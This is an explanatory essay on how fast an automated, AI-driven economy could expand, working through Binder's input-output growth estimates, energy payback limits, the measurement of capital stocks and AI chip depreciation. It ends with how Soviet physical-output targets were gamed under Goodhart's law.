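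A single machine can pay for itself much faster than an economy can double. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 humanoid robot that works day and night, replaces labor worth $30 an hour, and earns back its cost in six weeks. But the robot also needs a factory, tools, materials and power, and the economy has to double its supply of those too.

### Many industries at once

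Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy with fixed production methods could expand. The balance for an economy growing at rate *g* is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx* + *c*

where *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. Per unit of output, *A* gives the materials and services that each industry uses up, *D* the equipment it has to replace, and *B* the equipment and buildings it holds. People consume *c*. If they consume nothing and reinvest everything, the equation becomes

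(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The value of *g* that solves this with every output positive is the Von Neumann growth rate, and *x* is the mix of output that sustains it.

Suppose an economy has only machine shops and steelworks. Each $1 of yearly machine output requires $1 of installed machines and uses up 50 cents of steel. Each $1 of yearly steel output requires $2 of installed machines. Ore and power are free, and 10% of machines wear out each year. To make $100 of machines a year, the economy needs $100 of machines in the shops and another $100 in the steelworks to produce the $50 of steel they use. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 add to the stock, so the stock grows by 80/200, or 40% a year.

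An economy that starts with too many steelworks can't grow that fast at first:

| Year | Machines in machine shops | Machines in steelworks | New machines made | Growth of total stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $50 | $150 | $50 | 15% |
| 2 | $95 | $135 | $95 | 31% |
| 3 | $151 | $151 | $151 | 40% |

Growth more than doubles in two years without any improvement in technique, because the owners put new machines where machines are scarcest. Growth in a real economy that had just automated its labor would accelerate for the same reason.

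### Estimates from American data

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), solved this equation for the United States. Binder used tables for 398 industries in 2017 and added two industries, one making robots and the other selling computing. Each row of the table below includes one more cost than the row above it.

| Assumption | Current working hours | Emergency utilisation | Yearly growth at emergency utilisation | Every hour of the week |
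| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 134% | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing replace workers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 120% | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 101% | 1.20 |
| New capital arrives with a delay | 0.45 | 0.59 | 80% | 0.95 |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 38% | 0.57 |

"Emergency utilisation" is the round-the-clock production that American manufacturers say they could manage in a crisis such as a war. Binder thinks an automated economy would do somewhat better. At 0.59, such an economy would double in 1.2 years.

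Replacing workers costs little in the model. One robot does the work of about four people because it runs nearly all 8,760 hours of the year, and one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, does the cognitive work of 130. The server figure assumes that 10¹⁵ operations a second could match a human brain, but plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46.

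Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If new capital takes *L* years to enter service, and nothing wears out, the one-industry formula becomes

*g* = *a* e^(−*gL*)

because the machines that start work today date from when the economy was smaller. With *a* = 0.8 and a two-year delay, growth falls from 0.8 to 0.38. Doubling *a* to 1.6 then raises it only to 0.54. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Most factories take one to two years to build, but the delay is about half the construction time, because builders install some of the materials only at the end.

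The last row uses a standard model of saving, in which

growth = (maximum rate − ρ) / θ

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Binder's figures fit ρ of about 10% and θ of about 1.5. This still has people reinvesting 0.32/0.59 = 54% of output after replacing worn-out capital. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest for replacement, according to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. An economy with a maximum rate of 0.59 would have to reinvest 44% of its net output to reach the 30% threshold. The same article has an economy that reinvests half its output doubling every 20 months, but that appears to leave out mining costs and delays. With them, doubling would take 28 months.

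The headline rates overstate how far growth would exceed the threshold. With current working hours and the same model of saving, growth is only 26% a year. Building an economy four times as large would also use up most of the world's oil. Binder finds that an all-electric economy would have a growth rate of only 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power, instead of 0.79. Allowing for similar delays and saving would lower these rates to roughly 20–25% a year. Binder has since agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough.

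In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that adapting production to cheap robot labor could raise the rate to 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Automated firms wouldn't need offices or driver's cabs, and they could return to older methods that used more labor and less machinery. The Von Neumann rate for American production methods has more than halved since 1947 because firms kept replacing workers with equipment. This estimate is less certain than the original because some of its inputs are an AI model's guesses, unsupported by measurements, about how far engineers could lighten each kind of equipment.

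The basic result also holds outside the United States. With free labor and current working hours, the United States and 15 other rich economies have broadly similar rates, from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. That range excludes Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable.

 

### Two quicker estimates

Davidson and Hadshar, in their Forethought note, reach a similar answer with much less data. American manufacturers held $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so they could reproduce their capital in 5.4/2.6 = 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. The calculation leaves out wear, as well as the mines and power plants that factories depend on.

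The note's other calculation starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. The note lengthens this to one or two years, because a growing robot industry would have to build new factories and couldn't do so in weeks. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. The main text suggests a doubling time of about a year, but an appendix ends with "a few years".

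The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it would be if the two analyses were independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the manufacturing calculation, and Davidson commented on Binder's work.

They also expect the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. They suggest that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Their most aggressive extrapolation gives a doubling time of less than a second, which mainly shows that learning curves are unreliable when extended that far.

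### The change in what the economy makes

An economy growing at its maximum rate would make very different things from today's. Binder gives these shares of American output:

| Industry | Share now | Share at maximum growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
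| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries grow from 10% of output to 62%. Robots and data centres together make up less than 2%, so counting only robots and chips would miss most of the expansion. The shares use today's prices, which would change a great deal, but a sixteenfold rise in machinery's share would be easy to see at any plausible prices.

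In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder splits the economy into 71 industries and models the fastest transition that keeps consumption at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow slowest, taking 2.4 years to double at emergency utilisation and 4.3 years at current working hours.

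With emergency utilisation, a half-year delay and half of output going to investment, utilities again take 4.3 years to double, but the second doubling takes only 2.3 years. Growth therefore averages about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. China's electricity production grew 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007, according to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, so for the first four years electricity figures might look like those of an unusually strong industrial boom. Machinery output would be an earlier sign, particularly if it kept doubling while factories added no workers.

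### Energy payback

An economy's growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time of any input it needs. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. Even if an economy used all its electricity to make more panels, its electricity supply could grow by at most 10% a day.

Binder estimates that in an economy powered by present-day solar farms, the farms would take about 1.57 years to generate the electricity used to make everything they require. Growth therefore can't exceed 1/1.57, or 0.64 a year, and the estimate for the economy as a whole is 0.48 a year. Machine tool makers could reproduce their own tools in about a month, so electricity would be the main constraint.

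Much of the material in a solar panel keeps it working outdoors for 25 years. That durability matters little if the economy doubles every year, because a panel's later output would be a tiny fraction of the total. Binder therefore sketches a panel designed to last one year, made of plastic film with a very thin layer of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. A square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so it generates that much energy in 4,100,000 / 40 seconds, or 28 hours.

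Cables, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line raise the payback time to about ten days. Binder calculates that the energy supply could double every 16 days after accounting for the factories and the time needed to build them. Other versions of the design give doubling times of 9 to 23 days.

These figures show what physics might allow, but nobody has built such a system. Manufacturers don't yet produce this kind of perovskite cell at scale, and researchers have tested a catalyst in the batteries for only hundreds of hours. Supplying 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use, would take more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Growth at that pace would also be brief, because six doublings would multiply energy use 64-fold in about three months, bringing it close to the level at which waste heat starts to matter. Solar panels do add less heat than other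 sources.

### What could make growth slower

Binder's most disputed assumption is that machines can do all the work in industry. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, would restrain growth even as machines took over other tasks. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the rest could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short.

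At a rate of 0.59, that would take five years. If people still had to do a quarter of the tasks, production could grow only fourfold, which would take a little over two years. Growth would be explosive in either case, but it would soon end unless someone automated the remaining tasks. The reply also assumes that the freed workers could do the remaining work, which is doubtful if that work is repairing chip-making equipment. Binder more convincingly points out that industry could grow this way without machines replacing doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

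Binder's calculation also gives very little indication of how likely an industrial explosion is, though it shows that one is possible. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, made this point. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but think the economic effects will lag. Their forecast is for GDP and doesn't assume full automation, so both it and Binder's calculation could be right.

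South Korea's capital stock grew about 13% a year at the peak of its boom, far below the 80% that a rate of 0.59 implies. This shows how hard it is to build quickly, but South Korea needed workers for every new factory, a constraint that fully automated industry wouldn't face. Low investment wouldn't necessarily prevent an explosion. In a simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into a self-reproducing industry, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%.

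Lack of demand could slow this growth. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day, and others replied that rival states in an arms race could absorb any amount of production. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand for goods could therefore support at least three doublings, provided that people who had lost their wages could still pay. After that, demand is more likely to limit growth, because richer people tend to spend more on things like medical devices, whose value depends more on design than on the amount of material.

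Chips may be the hardest input to scale up. Another reader of the series suspected that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year would be difficult with current technology, however much money companies spent. Binder replied that chip production needs only a small part of the economy's capital and that companies could make up for long lead times by expanding more. But Binder had not studied the question in detail and acknowledged that a bottleneck within a broader industry might not show up in the tables.

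Chips could still limit growth even if they are a small share of capital, because robots can't work without them. The tables also assume that doubling an industry's equipment doubles its output, which is more plausible for steelworks than for the few companies that can make the most advanced chip-making machines. Sales of AI computing capacity have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, faster than the 1.8-fold that a rate of 0.59 requires. But much of that growth came from better chips, whereas Binder's model holds technology fixed.

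## Measuring the stock of physical capital

How fast industry could reproduce itself depends on how much equipment it needs to produce a given output, so estimates of that speed require accurate figures for existing capital. Statisticians usually calculate these figures by adding up past investment and subtracting what they assume has worn out, because few countries count their machines and buildings directly. Other researchers estimate the stock in tonnes, which avoids prices but gives a very different picture of the AI boom.

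### Adding up past investment

The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009) describes the perpetual inventory method as the most widely used way to measure capital stocks. Its basic formula is

*K*ₜ = (1 − δ)*K*ₜ₋₁ + *I*ₜ

where *K*ₜ is the stock at the end of year *t*, *I*ₜ is that year's investment after correcting for price changes, and δ is the share of the old stock lost to depreciation, which covers both wear and obsolescence.

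Investment is fairly easy to measure, but depreciation is much harder because most companies use their machines until they scrap them, leaving few second-hand prices to observe. According to Poleg's dashboard of official data, US depreciation in 2024 was 2.8% of the stock for business structures, 13.7% for equipment and 24.4% for intellectual property such as software.

A simpler version of the method gives every asset a fixed working life, as the official robot count does. Suppose companies have invested $100 billion a year for a long time, then raise this to $200 billion and keep it there:

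| Years after the rise | Stock, five-year life | Growth that year | Stock, fifteen-year life | Growth that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500 billion | – | $1,500 billion | – |
| 1 | $600 billion | 20% | $1,600 billion | 7% |
| 5 | $1,000 billion | 11% | $2,000 billion | 5% |
| 10 | $1,000 billion | 0% | $2,500 billion | 4% |
| 15 | $1,000 billion | 0% | $3,000 billion | 3% |

Investment is identical in both cases, but after ten years one stock has stopped growing and the other is still growing 4% a year.

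Estimates of the capital stock are sensitive to the assumed depreciation rates. American rates rest mostly on research from the 1980s, and Statistics Canada has since found faster rates, especially for buildings. Applying the Canadian rates to American investment from 1985 would cut the net business capital stock in 2018 from $25.2 trillion to $14.8 trillion. The choice of rates matters less for detecting explosive growth, since it would change the stock's yearly growth by about a percentage point.

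### Gross stock, net stock and capital services

"Capital stock" can mean several things. Suppose a company buys one $100 machine a year, and each works perfectly for five years before it breaks. Just after a purchase, the company has five machines. Its gross stock is $500, the cost of buying them all new. Its net stock is about $300 (100 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 20), because the older machines have fewer years left. The net stock measures wealth, but it is a poor guide to production here, since all five machines are equally productive.

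For production, economists prefer capital services, the work that the stock does in a year. They value these services at what it would cost to rent each asset, which is roughly

yearly rent = price × (rate of return + depreciation rate)

At a 7% return, $100 of buildings that depreciate 3% a year would rent for $10 a year, while $100 of servers that depreciate 30% would rent for $37. If an economy has $900 of buildings and $100 of servers and the number of servers doubles, the net stock grows 10%. Capital services, measured by these rents, grow 29%, from $127 to $164. An AI boom should therefore show up sooner in capital services than in the net stock.

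### How long does an AI chip last?

*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026) explains that if a company pays $40,000 for a chip and expects it to last four years, it records depreciation of $10,000 a year. Assuming eight years would halve that expense and raise reported profits. Large cloud companies used to assume that servers lasted three or four years and now assume five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper 2026). In early 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

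The investor Michael Burry believes that the chips have a useful life of two to three years and that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. The National Law Review reports Nvidia's reply that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years, which reflects how they actually use them. Amazon's cloud business estimates that its chips and servers last five to six years, according to Fortune (2026).

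The physical evidence favours longer lives for chips. According to Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026), Google's cloud business retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after the model's launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. Many of those chips were probably installed well after launch, so their working lives were shorter. At one American research cluster, operators replaced only 0.36% of A100 chips and 0.82% of H100s a year. Chips in the French supercomputer Jean Zay run intensively for five or six years and then move to lighter work, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

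A chip that still works may be worth very little. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that by March 2026 the second-hand price of the V100 had fallen 99.4% since 2018 and that of the A100 84.2% since 2020, average declines of 48% and 27% a year. The A100's price nonetheless suggests a useful life of more than three years. Nearly six years after release, it still sold for 16% of its original price, whereas a six-year accounting schedule would have written it down to about 3%. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that shortages distort its prices.

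People disagree about how long chips last partly because they define a chip's "life" differently. According to Fortune, the investor Chris Brightman argues that chips have short lives. He counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital. That test is sensible for judging whether the chip was worth buying, but wrong for measuring the productive stock, because the owner has already spent the purchase price and will keep running the chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run. The exception is a data centre short of electricity, whose owner may scrap working chips to free power for better ones.

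Investment in AI chips can be profitable despite their short lives. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, calculate that a fully used rack of AI chips pays for itself in about a year at quoted rental prices. Cooper doesn't find the companies' estimates unreasonable, but thinks the accounting rules may make depreciation too low in the early years. That seems right, since a chip earns most when it is new and the usual method charges the same amount every year.

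The choice of life can decide whether the stock appears to be growing explosively. American companies invested $271 billion in computers and related equipment in 2025, up from $179 billion in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment*. Adding up that series, without correcting for prices, gives these gross stocks:

| Assumed life | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
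| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | $328 billion | $449 billion | 37% |
| Three years | $488 billion | $599 billion | 23% |
| Four years | $635 billion | $759 billion | 19% |

If Burry were right about a two-year life, the stock would be smaller but would have grown by more than 30%. The series includes office computers as well as AI servers, so it understates growth in AI equipment.

### The Cambridge controversy

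Depreciation is a practical difficulty. In 1953, the economist Joan Robinson raised a more basic one when she asked what unit anyone could use to measure a quantity of "capital". Her question started a long dispute between economists in Cambridge, England, and others in Cambridge, Massachusetts, including Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow.

Nobody can add looms to blast furnaces without using prices, and the prices of machines depend on the rate of profit. Suppose machine A takes $100 of labor just before it is sold, while machine B takes $60 of labor five years earlier, perhaps because its timber has to season. The maker of machine B has money tied up for five years and must earn the going rate of profit on it, so machine B costs 60 × (1 + *r*)⁵:

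| Rate of profit | Price of A | Price of B | Value of ten of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $100 | $77 | $1,766 |
| 12% | $100 | $106 | $2,057 |
| 50% | $100 | $456 | $5,556 |

The value of the stock triples without any change in the machines. This was a problem for the textbook theory that the quantity of capital determines the rate of profit, because measuring the quantity requires knowing the rate. Samuelson conceded in 1966 that the simple version of the theory could fail, because a production method could be the cheapest at both low and high rates of profit but not at rates in between.

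National accountants avoid the problem by measuring growth in the capital stock instead of its absolute quantity. They use observed prices and chain-weight the growth of each narrow type of asset, as they do for GDP, but with shares of rental costs as the weights. If profit rates change little from year to year, so do the weights. In the example, using shares of value as the weights for simplicity, doubling the number of A machines raises the stock by 57% with prices at a 5% profit rate and by 49% with prices at a 12% profit rate.

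This reply is weaker during a growth explosion. An automated economy that could double in little more than a year would probably have much higher profit rates than today's economy, and at a profit rate of 50%, the same doubling of A machines counts as only 18% growth. The dispute again makes no difference to measured growth if every major type of equipment is growing by 30%, because any set of weights then gives 30%.

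### Weighing the stock

Measuring capital in tonnes avoids prices and profit rates. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the world's stock of materials in buildings, infrastructure, machines and other lasting goods had grown 23-fold since 1900, or roughly 3% a year. Maintaining and expanding the stock took about half of the resources people extracted each year. In their press release on idw, a German science news service, they called for economic growth without growth in the stock.

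Their method is perpetual inventory, measured in tonnes instead of dollars. Streeck, Dammerer and colleagues (2021), in *The role of socio-economic material stocks for natural resource use*, applied a similar model to the United States. For 13 materials, they added each year's inputs and subtracted what had reached the end of its life, assuming average lifetimes of 52 years for concrete, 34 for steel and 10 for plastics. Estimates of the stock in tonnes therefore still depend on assumptions about how long things last.

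*Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri et al., 2020) used later figures from Krausmann's group to estimate the mass of all solid objects that people have made and still use. The estimate leaves out demolished buildings and rock that miners merely moved. The total was about 35 billion tonnes in 1900, or 3% of the dry mass of all living things. It has doubled about every 20 years and overtook the dry mass of living things, at 1,100 billion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. Including the water in living things would move the date to about 2037. The crossover illustrates how much people have built, but it doesn't measure how fast the economy is growing.

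The growth rates are more useful:

| Measure | Period | Yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World human-made mass | Past century | about 3.5% |
| World human-made mass, fastest years | After the Second World War | just over 5% |
| US material stock | 1870–2017 | 3.5% |
| Chinese material stock | 2000–2020 | 5.6% |
| Chinese steel in use | 2000–2020 | over 9% |
| US real investment in computers | 2025 | 49.1% |

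The Chinese figures come from *Gridded material stocks in China*, which maps a rise from 73 to 219 billion tonnes. The last row, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment*, is a flow, so it can change much faster than the stocks above it.

According to *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*, the world's material stock has grown almost exactly in line with real GDP over the long run. This relationship has weakened in the United States, which makes the stock a less reliable proxy for GDP there. Streeck and colleagues found that the US stock per person peaked at 323 tonnes in 2007 and had fallen to 317 by 2017, although people were richer by then. About 2.3 billion tonnes entered the US stock in 2017 and 1.7 billion left it, so the stock of 103 billion tonnes grew by at most 0.6%.

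The world series is also out of date, because Elhacham and colleagues had data only up to 2015 and extrapolated the rest. An extrapolated series could not show a change of pace that began this year. *From extraction to end‐uses and waste management* (Wiedenhofer, Streeck and colleagues, 2024) has since presented a more detailed world model.

### Why a data centre hardly registers

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack with 72 AI chips costs about $3 million, or $4.5 million with its share of the building, power and cooling. Such a rack weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes. If American companies had spent all $271 billion of their 2025 computer investment on these racks, they would have bought about 90,000, weighing 126,000 tonnes in total. That is about 0.0001% of the American material stock. Even if the buildings and power plants supporting the racks weighed a thousand times as much, they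 would equal only about 5% of the material that enters the stock in a normal year.

Most of the stock's mass is gravel, concrete and asphalt. Steel makes up 4%, so doubling the steel in use would raise the total by only 4%. A chip can also become twice as fast without getting heavier, so total mass would not reveal explosive growth confined to computing. Total mass would rise faster if machines began building factories and power plants at great speed, but this growth would be visible sooner in the stocks of steel and copper.

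### An ambiguous ratio

Economists often divide the capital stock by yearly output. A typical capital-output ratio for a rich country is about 3, meaning that $3 of capital supports $1 of output a year. It might seem that this ratio should rise in an economy filling up with machines, but it could move either way. In this invented example, companies build for two years before the new equipment does much:

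| Year | Capital at start | Output | Growth of output | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 100 | – | 3.0 |
| 1 | 315 | 103 | 3% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 335 | 107 | 4% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 365 | 139 | 30% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 420 | 181 | 30% | 2.3 |

The ratio rises while the stock of machines grows faster than output, then falls once each machine produces more. Someone looking only at the ratio in year 2 could not tell the start of explosive growth from a wasteful building boom, or from a recession in which output fell and machines stood idle. A fall is ambiguous too, because the ratio also drops when companies stop replacing old equipment and use the rest more intensively.

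Sustained explosive growth does put a ceiling on the ratio. If an economy invests a share *s* of its output and both capital and output grow at a steady rate *g*, then

capital / output = *s* / (*g* + δ)

With 25% of output invested, 5% depreciation and 3% growth, the ratio of capital to output is 3.1. At 30% growth and the same investment share, it would be 0.7, and even an economy that invested all its output could not hold it above 2.9. A country that reported 30% growth year after year with a ratio still above 3 would have to be depreciating capital too slowly in its accounts, using the wrong prices or overstating its output.

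## What happened when Soviet planners made physical output the target

Anyone can weigh steel or count machines without knowing their prices. The Soviet Union relied on such measures more than any other large economy, from the late 1920s until its collapse in 1991. Its government used them to report what factories had produced and to tell factories what to produce next. People's bonuses depended on these measures, so the Soviet record shows what happens to physical indicators when they become targets.

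### Planning by material balances

For each important product, planners drew up a material balance, a table that compared planned supplies with planned uses. For steel, supply was domestic production plus imports and any stocks, and uses included machine building, construction and exports. Domestic production was the sum of what planners had ordered each enterprise (a state-owned firm) to make, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017).

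The difficulty was that every balance affected others. Suppose planners want more tractors, which need an extra 10 tonnes of steel. If each tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal, and each tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel for mining equipment, the extra steel *x* has to satisfy

*x* = 10 + 0.1*x*

which gives 11.1 tonnes. Planners who order only the 10 tonnes for the tractors will leave some factory short. This is a tiny version of the input-output problem that Leontief studied, and the real one had thousands of products. Merchants and Mechanics quotes the economist Alec Nove's example of a decision to produce more oil in Siberia. It requires machinery and other supplies, each of which has its own requirements, and planners could not hope to trace them all. In practice they relied heavily on figures from previous years.

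Many factories had targets in tonnes, metres or numbers of units. But as Harrison (2002) explains in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, industrial products were too varied for Moscow to control more than a handful of basic ones this way. Most ministries and firms had to meet a target for gross output instead.

### Counting the same cloth three times

Gross output, or *val* in Russian, was the value of everything a firm made at the planners' prices. Nobody subtracted the materials that the firm had bought from other firms, so the total for industry counted intermediate products again at each stage. An invented example with three stages:

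| Enterprise | Materials bought | Gross output | Value added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spinning mill | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Weaving mill | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| Clothing factory | 160 | 250 | 90 |
| Total | – | 510 | 250 |

Suppose a ministry splits the weaving mill in two. One half weaves undyed cloth and sells it for 140 to the other half, which dyes it. Gross output rises by 140 to 650. This 27% increase is close to the threshold for explosive growth, but value added is still 250 and the country has the same number of coats.

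The clothing factory can also raise its gross output on its own. If it switches to cloth that costs 40 more, at 200, and raises its own price by the same amount, its gross output grows 16% with no extra work from its workers. A manager with a gross output target therefore had a reason to prefer expensive materials.

Double counting inflates measured growth only if it increases. If every product had always passed through the same number of firms, gross output and value added would have grown at the same rate. According to the CIA, official Soviet growth figures were too high for two reasons: increased double counting and disguised inflation.

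### What managers did about their targets

Harrison calls Soviet production statistics a strong illustration of Goodhart's law. The law holds that an indicator becomes distorted once someone uses it to control people's behavior, because those people change what they do to score well.

Steelmakers with targets in tonnes made sheet too thick. Sheet that is 3 millimetres thick weighs 50% more than 2-millimetre sheet of the same area, so a mill that accepted orders for thin sheet might miss its target. Trucks made pointless journeys because transport plans were set in tonne-kilometres. One factory avoided making a better model of chemical equipment because it was lighter than the old one. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained publicly that chandeliers were too heavy because their makers had targets in tonnes. He also complained about oversized sofas, which were the easiest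 way for furniture makers to meet targets in roubles.

The best-known example, a factory that fulfils its whole plan with one gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, not from a documented case. Newsweek reported in 1957 that a real factory on the Volga had made only small nails when its target was set by number and only large ones when it was set by weight, but the report may have been based on a joke.

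Targets also gave managers reasons to neglect variety and quality. Changing a design or introducing a better method interrupted production, which put that year's bonus at risk. So a factory might keep making large quantities of one familiar product while its customers went without the sizes they needed.

Managers also hid capacity. Suppose a factory can make 120 machines a year and has a target of 100. If it makes 120, the manager earns praise and a bonus, but next year's target may rise to 120. If it makes 102, the manager can earn a bonus every year with little effort. Harrison describes this as a tax on high productivity and a reward for hoarding machinery, materials and labor. Output figures could therefore overstate how useful production was and understate how much factories could produce.

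The Shchekino chemical works shows why promises to leave targets alone didn't solve this problem. From 1967 the factory could cut its workforce and share the saved wages among the remaining workers, as long as it met its output target. Within three years it had cut about 15% of its jobs, and output per worker had more than doubled. Officials then repeatedly changed the rules, withheld benefits and took back savings, while expecting the factory to maintain its higher productivity. By the early 1980s it was reportedly failing. Thousands of other enterprises had officially adopted the scheme, but Harrison thinks hardly any practised it.

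### Changing the target

In 1965 the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, announced a reform that was supposed to replace gross output with sales as the main target, so that factories would earn nothing for goods nobody bought. Firms would keep part of their profits and have more stable targets. The reformers also wanted to control value added, to remove the reward for using expensive materials.

Sales and profits are useful guides only if prices reflect what things cost and how much people want them. Soviet officials set tens of thousands of prices, mostly by adding a markup to past average costs. They revised wholesale prices in 1966–67, but no committee could keep so many prices up to date. Managers used their new freedom to drop products that society needed but that earned too little. Planners then took back control of those decisions, and the government quietly shelved the reform in the early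 1970s.

The government tried again in July 1979 with a decree that made net output the target. Planners would credit each product with a standard allowance for the work done on it, so the clothing factory in the example would earn 90 per batch of coats whichever cloth it used. Factories no longer gained directly from using costly materials, but they could still favor products with generous allowances. Officials also had to set those allowances much as they had set prices. Planners came to meet their targets by lowering them, which people called "fulfilling the plan with the plan".

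The reforms' effect on growth is unclear. Harrison finds no strong evidence that the 1965 reform raised growth or that abandoning it caused the later slowdown.

### Soviet and American output

The physical counts had faults, but they recorded a great deal of real production. Soviet steel output fell from 18.3 million tonnes in 1940 to 12.3 million in 1945 and recovered to 23.3 million by 1949, according to the Soviet History Archive's *Soviet Industrial Output* (2000). It reached 91 million in 1965, having grown 10.5% a year since 1945. Electricity generation grew 13% a year over the same period. These are among the fastest long expansions of any large economy, though they started from a war-damaged economy and are still far below 30% a year.

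According to official statistics, the Soviet Union was making nearly twice as much steel and cement as the United States by 1985.

| Product | Soviet Union, 1965 | United States, 1965 | Soviet Union, 1985 | United States, 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude steel, million tonnes | 91 | 119 | 155 | 80 |
| Cement, million tonnes | 72 | 65 | 131 | 71 |
| Electricity, TWh | 507 | 1,060 | 1,540 | 2,470 |

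Yet the CIA put total Soviet output in 1987 at only 53% of the American level. Dividing the steel ratio by this output ratio suggests that the Soviet economy used about 3.6 times as much steel per unit of output. Some of this steel went into weapons, railways and factories that the country needed, but some went into machines that were heavier than necessary. Electricity was a better guide to output, since the Soviet Union generated 62% as much as the United States.

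Machine tools are harder to compare. Soviet factories made about 185,000 in 1965, but that figure counts a simple drill the same as an advanced lathe.

### How fast did the Soviet economy grow?

The Soviet statistical office, the CIA and the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin gave very different estimates of Soviet growth. Harrison compares their yearly growth rates. The last row of the table shows the compounded growth.

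| Period | CIA | Khanin | Official |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950–1960 | 5.2% | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| 1960–1965 | 4.8% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| 1965–1970 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| 1970–1975 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| 1975–1980 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| 1980–1985 | 1.8% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| 1985–1987 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Output in 1987 (1950 = 1) | 3.9 | 4.0 | 10.7 |

The official figures and Khanin's estimates measure net material product, which excludes depreciation and most consumer services, while the CIA's estimates measure gross national product. That difference is too small to explain why the official series grows more than tenfold and the other two only fourfold.

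In 1987 Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin made the argument to the Soviet public in a literary magazine. They estimated that national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, compared with an official increase of more than 80-fold.

Much of the gap came from disguised inflation. If a factory replaced a 1,000-rouble tractor with a slightly different one at 1,300 roubles, and planners accepted the new price, official output per tractor rose 30%. This was especially common in machinery, where products were complex and hard to compare. The CIA avoided the problem by building its own indexes from samples of individual products. In this case, physical counts helped correct the monetary figures.

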